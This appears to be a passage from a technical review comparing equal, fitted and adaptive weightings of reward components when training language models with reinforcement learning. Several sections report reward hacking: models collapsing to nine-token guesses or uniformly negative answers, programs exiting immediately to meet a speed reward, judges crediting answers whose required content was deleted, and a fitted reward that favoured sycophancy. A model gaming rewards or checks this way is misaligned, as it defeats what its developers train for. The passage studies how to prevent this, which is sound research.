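Suppose a manuscript has 6,000 words and half the words in a 300-word review match it. Then $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 0.025 and the score is 0.028. If the review doubles in length and half its words still match, the score rises to 0.055. A further penalty for scattered matches can at most halve the score. Manuscripts also use their main terms many times, so a review can gain matches by repeating them.

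However, METEOR's weight overstates its influence, because its values are so small. The weight on METEOR was 54 times the weight on suggestions, but during GRPO training REMOR-H's METEOR score rose by only 0.041, while its score for suggestions rose by 0.145. METEOR therefore added about 15 times as much to the reward as suggestions did. This was about 90% of the total increase, so the researchers' explanation still holds.

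The small values also mean that equal weights almost ignored METEOR, which made up less than 1% of REMOR-U's own reward. The experiment therefore compared a reward that barely counted overlap with one based mostly on it. The weights from constrained optimization, a different fitting method, fall in between. Under them, METEOR would account for only about 5% of the total score of REMOR-U's reviews, compared with 63% under the chosen weights. REMOR-H's failure is evidence against one unstable fit, and more moderate fitted weights might have done better.

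The judgment of quality is also uncertain because Taechoyotin and Acuna knew which model had written each review. They call for a blinded evaluation by experts. REMOR-U may also have started with an advantage, since Taechoyotin and Acuna used equally weighted scores to select the training reviews.

Among the systems that Taechoyotin and Acuna compared, two that use several cooperating AI agents had METEOR scores of 0.050 and 0.067, against 0.029 for human reviewers and 0.009 for a simpler system. The earlier study that supplied the votes had found that people rated agent-based reviews above human ones. Perhaps voters liked reviews that dealt closely with the paper, and those reviews naturally shared more words with it. Word overlap would then have predicted the votes well, but a policy could raise it without writing reviews that dealt more closely with the paper.

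The researchers wanted to correct AI reviewers' tendency to praise too much, but equal weights reward praise as much as criticism. In REMOR-U's reviews, the share of sentences with praise rose from 26% to 61%, compared with 13% for human reviewers. Its average sentence also counted toward nearly four of the eight categories, compared with 1.6 for a human reviewer's. This could mean that its sentences were dense and useful, or that they scored well with the classifier without being more useful.

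### Weights that follow a conversation

The other direct comparison favoured learned weights. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to give emotional support. Their method, CARE, scores each reply on how well it understands the user's situation, acknowledges their feelings and helps them move forward. Before each reply, a separate language model reads the conversation so far, writes criteria for these three dimensions and gives the dimensions weights that sum to one.

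The researchers trained this rubric writer on about 1,500 example rubrics and then on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. They froze it before training the policy, so the weights depended on the conversation but not on how training was going. All the replies in a GRPO group had the same weights.

Suppose a distressed user has just begun to talk. A comforting reply scores 0.4 on understanding, 0.9 on feelings and 0.2 on moving forward, and a reply full of advice scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, the advice scores higher overall, by 0.57 to 0.50. With weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the comforting reply scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.42.

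Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the weights by repeating the training with every dimension weight set to one third and the method for writing criteria unchanged. They also tried other changes to the rubric. They tested the policies on SentientBench, a benchmark of conversations with simulated users, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Score | Successful conversations | Failed conversations |
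|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and criteria | 91.4 | 72.3% | 2.0% |
| Equal weights, learned criteria | 64.2 | 34.3% | 24.0% |
| Learned weights, same six criteria every turn | 41.6 | 1.3% | 41.3% |
| Rubric writer without preference training | 28.2 | 10.7% | 62.0% |

Equal weights lowered the score by 27 points, far more than the standard deviations over three random seeds, which were about 2 points or less for the two rewards. If the seeds cover only the evaluation, these standard deviations leave out variation between training runs. The benchmark score is also more informative than the rewards in *REMOR*, because neither policy trained on it directly. But the judge that graded replies during training was another DeepSeek model, so the policy may have learned to write replies that DeepSeek judges score highly.

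The full method also did well with judges from Google and OpenAI, and 15 annotators with backgrounds related to psychology chose its replies over those of two earlier methods 51.5% of the time. Those comparisons did not include the policy trained on equal weights.

The experiment doesn't show why the learned weights helped, because they differ from equal weights in their average values and also change from turn to turn. On average they emphasize feelings early in a conversation and understanding after about the eighth turn, and they give little weight to moving forward throughout. Training a policy on one fixed set of weights with the same averages would separate the two effects, but Huang and colleagues did not do this. Much of the gain could come just from giving less weight to moving forward.

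Such large differences would have been hard to predict from tests on existing replies. On 166 held-out pairs, the final rubric writer scored the preferred reply higher 59.4% of the time and tied 11.5% of the time. The version without preference training scored it higher 47.6% of the time and tied 24.1% of the time. With ties counted as half, agreement was 65.2% and 59.7%, a gap that could be chance in a sample this small. Yet the policies trained with the two rubric writers scored 91.4 and 28.2, respectively. The weights were not the only cause, since the two versions also wrote different criteria. Ties may also have mattered, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of replies that all have the same score.

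Training conversations lasted eight turns, so the policy could have steered them toward topics where the weights suited it. The benchmark results suggest that any such steering did not stop the policy from improving, but the benchmarks did not test for steering.

### Fitted weights against hand-set ones

REMOR-H's weights came from a small set of votes. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier avoided this problem by generating the labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote rules for how a chatbot should answer unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A language model estimated the probability that each of several statements was true of an answer, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. The total reward was

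$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{model}} + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k$$

where $R_{\text{model}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness and the $\phi_k$ are 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of request. Five of these features are the probabilities that the answer belongs to classes such as "ideal" or "disallowed".

For each of about 6,700 prompts, the researchers generated four answers of different quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The rules determined the correct order, so no votes were needed. The researchers then fitted the weights with a hinge loss on the total reward. If the reward model scores the forbidden answer 2 points above the ideal refusal, the rules must favour the refusal by 3 points, putting it 1 point ahead in total, before the loss for that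 pair falls to zero. The fit therefore also determines how much weight the rules get relative to the reward model.

About 300 prompts per type of request were enough for a low error rate. For requests that should be refused, that gives around 1,500 ranked pairs to fit 20 weights, and the team could always generate more, so estimation error was a minor concern. But the team fitted the weights to synthetic answers, which may differ from those a policy learns to write.

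Mu and colleagues tried hand-set weights on the probabilities of five answer classes: 1 for an ideal answer, 1/3 for an acceptable one, −1/3 for an unacceptable or illogical one, and −1 for forbidden content. They trained one policy with these weights and another with all of them multiplied by ten. They did not train on equal weights. Because the five probabilities sum to one, equal weights would have added the same amount to every answer's reward, whether the answer was ideal or forbidden.

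The factor of ten matters because the reward model's score does not change with the weights. In the example above, the smaller weights would favour the ideal refusal over the forbidden answer by at most 2 points, just enough to cancel the reward model's preference, while the larger weights would favour it by up to 20 points.

The policies trained on hand-set weights generally refused more harmless requests than the policy trained on fitted weights, but they could also be safer. The policy trained on the larger hand-set weights was about as safe as one trained on human safety labels and refused far fewer harmless requests. The fitted weights gave a different balance between safety and refusals without clearly improving both. The policies also differed in more than their weights, since the fitted reward used the individual statements as well as the classes.

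The paper's main results concern the whole method. Members of the research team judged answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules with fitted weights | 97.3% | 97.0% |

This shows that a reward with a few fitted weights can work well in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how much the weights contribute.

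### Weights assigned by a judge

A developer can also ask a language model to set the weights for each task. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, compared this with hand-set weights, fixed for each type of task, when training AI agents to use software tools safely. Their rubrics cover four dimensions: the choice of tools, the inputs passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. When a model set the weights, it was the same model that wrote the task's rubric. The table gives each dimension's share of the total weight when a rubric uses all four.

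| Type of task | Tool choice | Tool inputs | Response | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50% | 8% | 42% | 0% |
| Sensitive | 29% | 24% | 18% | 29% |
| Benign | 11% | 11% | 11% | 67% |

The fixed weights already contain a good deal of human judgment. Helpfulness has two thirds of the weight on benign tasks and none on harmful ones, and none of these rows uses the equal weights of 25% that a plain average would give.

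Loye and colleagues trained three models with each version using GRPO. The fixed weights did better on safety every time, by 0.1 to 3.0 points. On ordinary tool use, they ranged from 1.0 point worse to 0.8 points better. Differences this small could be chance variation between training runs, but they give no reason to prefer the judge's weights. In Yang and colleagues' offline tests, weights that a model assigned directly were also hardly better than equal ones.

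Dropping a dimension from the rubric often had a larger effect. The full rubric with fixed weights gave a safety score of 84.1. Removing the response dimension lowered the score by 12.0 points, and removing tool choice lowered it by 5.7. Removing the dimension for tool inputs raised it by 6.2 points but lowered performance on ordinary tool use by 3.8. The exact weights seem to have mattered less here than which dimensions the rubric included, though both versions used weights that a person or model had chosen with care. Equal weights might have done worse than either.

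### Labels that reward the wrong behaviour

More data makes fitted weights more precise, but it doesn't help if the labels favour something the developer doesn't want. Most of the methods in *REMOR* gave criticism little or no weight, even though peer review guidelines encourage criticism. Taechoyotin and Acuna suspect that people perceive it as negative.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case with AI labels in *From Constitutions to Control*. They made a rubric from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. Three open-weight models each scored answers on 89 of the rubric's items and ranked the same answers according to the document. The researchers then fitted a linear reward to each model's rankings. The document discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but sycophancy had a positive weight in the reward fitted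 to the rankings from Google's Gemma. Its weight was near zero for Alibaba's Qwen and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

Because sycophancy was a separate item, the researchers could see the error and change the weight. They used the corrected reward to pick the best of several existing answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned the models on the chosen answers. To measure sycophancy, they asked the models to rate the same text once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including on types of text not in the training data. Some of the gap remained, partly because errors in scoring sycophancy can cause a more sycophantic answer to be chosen even under a large penalty.

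The researchers also fitted weights that could not reverse an item's intended direction, so undesirable behaviour could never earn a reward, and the results were similar. This restriction would have ruled out the positive weight on sycophancy, but it would not have prevented REMOR-H's failure, since overlap with the manuscript looks like a desirable quality. Gaebler and colleagues did not include equal weights in their main comparisons. Their method also applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, because the policy only imitates existing answers.

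Missing examples can cause the same kind of error as biased labels. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human safety labels refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the training comparisons for such requests included a bad example, so the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety labels made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. Adding refusals as examples of poor answers produced a model that no longer refused everything.

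Limiting a reward to a set of named items can also keep some errors in the preference labels from affecting the policy. Gaebler and colleagues deliberately biased preference labels toward job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When they used ordinary neural reward models to select the training answers, the share of stereotyped recommendations the policies made rose with the bias in the labels. With the linear rubric reward, that share hardly changed. The rubric could penalize treating men and women differently, but none of its items recorded which group benefited, so the fitted weights could not directly reward the stereotype. They could still have rewarded it indirectly if another item had been correlated with stereotyped recommendations.

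## Training on equal weights and on weights that adapt

Equal weights need no preference labels, so they avoid the small samples and biased labels that spoiled some fitted weights. But if one reward is much easier to earn than another, a policy trained on the plain sum can learn to earn only the easy one. The strongest evidence for this comes from Li and colleagues, whose model was the basis of the earlier example about reasoning and guessing.

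### Why the easier reward wins

In the full model, an answer can earn a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. The policy chooses among three actions:

- Doing nothing useful earns neither reward.
- Pursuing the auxiliary reward always earns it, and also earns the primary reward with probability $\eta$.
- Pursuing the primary reward earns both with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$, and nothing the rest of the time.

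So $\eta$ describes how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ how often an honest attempt at the primary task succeeds. If each reward is worth 1, the auxiliary action has an expected total of $1+\eta$ and the primary action has $2\eta+(1-\eta)\rho$. The difference is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

which is positive whenever both probabilities are below 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the auxiliary action scores 1.10 and the primary action 1.01, even though honest attempts nearly always succeed. If the true weights are 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the auxiliary action is really worth 0.19 and the primary action 0.83.

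Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then move the policy all the way to the auxiliary action, wherever the policy starts. The theorem covers every *symmetric* rule, meaning one whose total stays the same when the two rewards are swapped, as long as earning one reward scores more than earning none and earning both scores at least as much as earning one.

Training can look healthy early on. In one calculation, the policy starts by choosing the primary action 45% of the time and the auxiliary action 5% of the time. Both are better than doing nothing, so at first the policy chooses the primary action more often and the true value rises. The auxiliary action takes over later, and the policy chooses it 99% of the time after about 10,000 updates. Other settings are much slower. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, one starting point needed a million updates, far more than any real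 training run.

The outcome is reward hacking only if the designer values the primary reward enough that $\rho w_P > w_A$, where $w_P$ and $w_A$ are the true weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this holds if honest attempts succeed more than a ninth of the time. If the true weights were equal, the auxiliary action would be the right choice. The harm therefore comes from weighting the two rewards equally when they differ in worth, not from adding them.

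### Training with a brevity reward or a faulty checker

Li and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on hard mathematics problems, with answers limited to 512 tokens. In one setting, the auxiliary reward went to answers under 200 tokens. In the other, it went to answers whose final number was negative, which imitates a faulty checker. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution.

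The table shows pass@4, the share of held-out problems with at least one right answer out of four. The last three rows are explained below.

| Reward used in training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
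| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Constrained weight | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Auxiliary credit only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

Trained with equal weights and the brevity reward, the 4B model ended up writing nine-token answers, which are bare guesses. It still did better than the untrained model, probably because the untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens and many hit the length limit.

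With the brevity reward, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 did somewhat better than equal weights on the 1.7B model and no better on the 4B model. Both models stayed far below the level reached by training on correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, the same weights preserved most of the 4B model's ability but not the 1.7B model's. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model, and nearly all final answers became negative at every weight, though this took longer with smaller weights.

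They found the same problem in programming. A reward for programs that run in under 60 milliseconds lowered the 4B model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350 under equal weights. A reward for finishing in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed, lowered it to 0.108. Many of the resulting programs exited immediately without solving anything.

Equal weights on brevity were less harmful for some other models. Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within a 128-token limit and got between 55% and 62% of answers right, compared with 77% after training on correctness alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had up to 4,096 tokens and a brevity threshold of 512, finished at 58% compared with 71%, although its accuracy varied widely during training. The negative-answer reward did far more harm under equal weights, leaving all five models the researchers tested with less than 7% of answers right.

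### How a small weight can vanish

A weight of 0.1 on the auxiliary reward looks cautious, but GRPO can cancel it. Suppose two answers in a group of eight earn only the auxiliary reward, with weight $w$, and the other six earn nothing. The group's mean is $0.25w$ and its standard deviation is $0.433w$ (dividing by eight), so the two answers get an advantage of

$$\frac{w-0.25w}{0.433w} = 1.73$$

The weight cancels out, so training reinforces these answers equally strongly whether the weight is 0.1 or 0.5. The weight matters only when another answer in the group earns the primary reward.

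| Group of eight answers | Advantage of a brief wrong answer, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Same, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two brief and wrong, six earning nothing | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| One right and long, two brief and wrong, five earning nothing | 1.29 | −0.13 |

Groups without a correct answer are common on hard problems. Before training, the 4B model got 4.8% of answers right. If it had the same chance on every problem, 67% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and differences in difficulty make the real share higher. Such groups become rarer as the model improves. This may be why the 4B model withstood the negative-answer reward at a weight of 0.1. It may have learned to solve enough problems before negative answers became common, while the 1.7B model learned more slowly.

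Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be when no answer can earn both rewards. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, any weight below the primary one is safe. At a 50% success rate, the auxiliary weight must be below about half or 29% of the primary weight, depending on how the policy starts. At 20%, even a thousandth of the primary weight leads to the auxiliary action. A real set of prompts includes some that the model almost never solves, so no single positive weight is safe for all of them.

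The cancellation comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean, would give the two brief answers an advantage of 0.375 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.075 at a weight of 0.1. In the calculations, Dr. GRPO is safe whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below the success rate $\rho$. The researchers trained with Dr. GRPO only at equal weights, and those runs also collapsed on both Qwen models. The benefit of combining it with a small weight therefore remains theoretical.

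### Credit for brevity only when the answer is right

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives no auxiliary credit unless the answer earns the primary reward:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer scores 0 however brief it is, a right but long answer scores 0.5, and a right and brief answer scores 1. If a group contains only wrong answers, all the scores are equal and the policy doesn't change.

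On the 4B model, this kept pass@4 at 0.581 and shortened the average answer from 310 tokens to 175. The choice of $\lambda$ mattered little. On the 1.7B model, values from 0.25 to 4 gave 25% to 28% correct answers, compared with 31% after training on correctness alone.

Partial credit for correct but long answers seems essential. The researchers also tried using the lower of the two rewards, which gives credit only to answers that are both correct and short. Short wrong answers get no reward under this rule either, yet the 4B model again collapsed to nine-token guesses. A lucky guess received the full reward, while a correct solution of more than 200 tokens received none.

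TAG did not prevent all unwanted shortening. With the 1.7B model, 39% of answers were brief and wrong, and only 16% were brief and right. After training on correctness alone, just 11% of answers were brief. Since brief wrong answers never earned a reward, the model probably learned to give brief answers to problems it could solve, then did the same on other problems.

In effect, the weight on brevity depends on the answer, but a policy can raise this weight only by satisfying the correctness checker. A policy that fools the checker also earns the brevity credit. The developer must also decide which reward comes first. When this isn't obvious, Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and putting first the one that moves the policy least from its original behaviour. In their Qwen tests, the auxiliary rewards moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as correctness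 did. They acknowledge that a small shift doesn't guarantee that the reward matches the true objective.

### A weight that falls to zero too late

Another approach is to set a target for the auxiliary reward and adjust its weight until the policy meets the target. Engineers call this constrained or *Lagrangian* weighting. Li and colleagues adapted a method of this kind that Moskovitz and colleagues published in 2024. The reward is $R_P + \nu R_A$, and after each batch the weight becomes

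$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + 0.05\,(0.5 - \bar R_A)\big)$$

where $\bar R_A$ is the share of answers that earned the auxiliary reward. The weight starts at 0.5, rises while fewer than half the answers earn the reward, and falls once more than half do. If every answer is brief, a weight of 0.5 reaches zero in 20 batches, and the policy then trains on correctness alone.

The method still collapsed in all four Qwen settings in the table. In the brevity runs, the policy had evidently stopped writing worked solutions by the time the weight reached zero. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy still produces, so later training on correctness could reinforce little except lucky guesses. The Llama models, however, kept more than 60% of answers right under the constrained brevity reward.

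The negative-answer runs were an unfair test of the method, because a model could not meet their target by solving the problems correctly. A model that does solve them gives a negative answer about 5% of the time, so the weight would grow by about 0.0225 per batch. After 23 batches the weight would exceed 1, and a negative answer would then get more reward than a correct one. A lower target might have avoided this.

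### Weights set by three signals

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the weights throughout training. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps a running estimate of each reward's mean $\mu_k$, its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and its change since the last step $\Delta_k$. With their default settings, it computes three signals:

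$$S_k = \log\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_k)}\big), \qquad V_k = 1+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad P_k = \log\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_k}\big)$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of all the means. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The first signal is large when a reward lags behind the others, the second when it varies a lot relative to its mean, and the third when it stagnates or falls. The weight of each reward is proportional to the product of its three signals, and the weights average 1.

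Suppose 25% of answers are right, 95% have the right format, 95% meet a length limit, and these shares are constant. The weights are then 2.73 on accuracy and 0.14 on each of the others. A wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements scores 0.27, and a right answer that meets neither scores 2.73. With equal weights of 1, the wrong answer would score 2 and the right answer 1.

The researchers trained two models on 10,000 mathematics problems, allowing up to 3,000 tokens per answer. The table gives average scores, out of 100, on three mathematics benchmarks.

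| Training | Qwen3-4B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, format | DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy | DeepSeek-Math-7B, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 8.5 | 19.9 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 15.9 | 97.8 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 18.6 | 97.2 |

Training with equal weights made Qwen3-4B much worse at mathematics than before. Its accuracy fell suddenly, from 26% to 9% between steps 35 and 40, while the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973. Equal weights nearly doubled the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, but that model was rarely right before training, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

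Equal weights imply that accuracy, format and length matter equally. By that standard, they did better than adaptive weights even on Qwen3-4B, where the plain average of the three scores was 75.4 with equal weights and 66.8 with adaptive ones. Adaptive weights are better only because accuracy matters more than format and length.

A fixed set of unequal weights might have achieved much of the same improvement. Yuan and colleagues tried a ratio of 2:1:1, which gave an accuracy of 45.9. But with these weights, a wrong answer in the right format and length still earns the same reward as a right answer that has neither. Adaptive weights can reach a ratio of about 20:1:1, as in the example above. A run with a fixed ratio of, for example, 10:1:1 would help show how much of the gain comes from adapting the weights and how much from favouring accuracy.

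The contribution of each signal is also uncertain. Without the progress signal, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 57.1. Yet under the formula, this signal lowers the priority score by less than 4% for a reward that rises by 0.01 per step. Either small changes in the weights have large effects on training, or chance variation between runs accounts for some of the difference.

The harm from equal weights also depended on the training algorithm. Accuracy with equal weights was 52.5 under GDPO, which rescales each reward separately, and 54.3 under PPO, an older algorithm that compares each answer's reward with a learned prediction, both only slightly below the untrained model's 55.9. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.2 and 57.8. However, in Li and colleagues' experiments, both Qwen models collapsed under both auxiliary rewards when trained with MO-GRPO, which also rescales each reward separately.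 Those runs had a much tighter limit on answer length.

Training with equal weights could also lower correctness when the other reward was for citing sources. On a benchmark of long-answer questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.9 to 71.7 but lowered its correctness score from 21.7 to 14.8. With adaptive weights, the citation score was 77.0 and the correctness score was 65.3. Adaptive weights improved correctness much less on Qwen3-4B, which scored 23.5 with them and 18.0 with equal weights.

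### Rewards that rise together

Several of the reward components in these failures are synthetic. Li and colleagues designed the negative-answer reward and the 3-millisecond limit so that almost no correct answer could satisfy either. None of the experimenters estimated weights from labels, so the results do not bear on the forecast combination puzzle itself.

Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues is the closest case to rival measures. It used ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which are highly correlated. Training with equal weights raised the average score from 57.9 to 78.9 on Qwen3-4B and from 77.8 to 81.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, and adaptive weights added only another 0.6 and 0.5 points. ArmoRM also graded the final answers, so the scores may partly reflect its errors. But we would expect such a small difference between the two weightings when a policy cannot easily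 raise one score at the expense of another.

### Adapting the weights on rubric criteria

Rubrics with many criteria usually fall between these extremes. The method of Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, adapts the weights separately for each prompt. The policy writes eight answers, and a judge scores each of them from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The method averages a criterion's scores, counting the answers with the highest total reward more heavily, and divides by 10 to get a degree of saturation $P_k$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the criterion's original weight by

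$$(1-P_k)^2$$

apart from a small constant and a rescaling that keeps the total weight the same. If two criteria start with equal weights and have saturations of 0.9 and 0.4, the second ends up with 36 times the weight of the first.

The table gives averages over six benchmarks of writing, conversation, science and health.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
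| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Weight on the lowest-scoring criterion | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Adaptive, starting from equal weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

Training on equal weights did not cause collapse here and improved every model by 8 to 11 points. Weights chosen by GPT-4o changed the result by only −0.2 to 0.9 points. Concentrating on the lowest-scoring criterion did worse than equal weights, as one might expect when criteria differ in importance.

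The adaptive weights scored 2.0 to 2.4 points higher than equal weights. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the weights needed to keep changing. On four benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 46.1 with equal weights, 48.6 with Focal Reward, and 46.0 when they computed the adaptive weights once and then froze them. This is better evidence for adaptation than Yuan and colleagues' 2:1:1 comparison, although weights computed at the start of training may not be the best fixed weights.

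A group of eight answers gives a noisy picture of how well a policy satisfies one criterion. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, collect more evidence before they change anything. They train a model on medical questions in stages, and after each stage a separate grading pass records which criteria the policy fails. Because each criterion applies to a single prompt, they pool criteria into groups. Criteria in a group have the same level of importance, from "nice to have" to a contraindication, and respond in the same way when one fact in the prompt changes. A criterion's weight is

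$$w_k = \omega_h\,e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar L)$$

where $\omega_h$ is the base weight for its level of importance, $L_g$ is the failure rate of its group, $\bar L$ is the average failure rate and $\eta$ is now a step size. With a step size of 0.5, a group that fails 60% of the time when the average is 40% gains about 10% in weight.

Three restrictions keep the weights close to the original priorities. The adjustments are centred to average zero, each has an upper and lower limit, and less important criteria cannot overtake more important ones of the same type. If the base weights were 1, 2, 4 and 8, no adjustment could more than double or halve a weight. These restrictions work much like shrinkage in forecasting, except that they keep the weights near human priorities rather than near equality.

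Freezing both the weights and the wording of the criteria lowered the score from 13.0 to 9.9 on HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark of health conversations, and from 26.4 to 22.0 on a benchmark of dental X-rays. The method also rewrites unclear criteria, so the weights account for only part of these differences.

Fan and Yoon then trained a fresh model on the final rubric from the start, without changing the rubric further. It scored 9.0 and 21.8, less than the 10.6 and 23.2 that ordinary GRPO achieved with a static judge. This suggests that useful weights depend on what the policy can already do. However, each configuration was trained only once, so chance may explain some of these gaps.

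### Whether a policy can steer adaptive weights

All three methods give more weight to whatever the policy does badly, so the policy influences the weights by design. This can limit some kinds of gaming, because a trick that raises one proxy's score also tends to lower that proxy's weight. But the methods cannot distinguish a trick from real improvement, so the trick also reduces the pressure to improve the quality that the proxy was meant to measure.

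Judges do make this kind of mistake. Fan and Yoon took answers that had earned credit on a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 70% of the time. Measuring failures in a separate grading pass, as MetaRubric does, reduces the risk only if that pass doesn't repeat the training judge's errors.

A proxy that the policy cannot satisfy honestly poses the opposite problem, because it keeps getting weight. Suppose AMRP combines accuracy, format and the negative-answer reward, and the policy earns them 60%, 90% and 5% of the time, with no recent change in those rates. The formula gives the negative-answer reward 92% of the total weight, accuracy 7% and format 1%, so the policy has a strong incentive to make every answer negative. Once it does, the weight moves back to accuracy, but the constrained runs show that a policy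 may not recover even after the weight on the bad reward reaches zero.

A proxy that no answer satisfies would be less dangerous under GRPO. It adds zero to every total, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the differences due to the other rewards to full size. The same rescaling that cancels the effect of a small weight would make a large weight on this proxy harmless. The danger arises when a few answers satisfy the proxy in a way the designer didn't intend.

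One of Yuan and colleagues' baselines comes close to the harmless case. It gives more weight to rewards with lower scores, and under PPO it ended with a format score of 2.4 out of 100. Format should therefore have received the most weight, yet accuracy was 55.7, almost the same as before training.

The main experiments on AMRP, MetaRubric and Focal Reward do not include a proxy that a policy cannot satisfy honestly but can easily satisfy with a trick. The constrained negative-answer runs come closest to testing this, and their policies collapsed. However, Li and colleagues designed those runs to compare ways of combining rewards, not to study how a policy moves the weights on its rewards. A direct test would add such a proxy to an adaptive method, record the proxy's weight throughout training, and repeat the run with the weights held constant.

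The three methods would probably not perform equally well. With base weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, MetaRubric could at most double the weight of the impossible criterion. Focal Reward would give a criterion with a saturation of zero about 100 times the weight of an equally important one with a saturation of 0.9.
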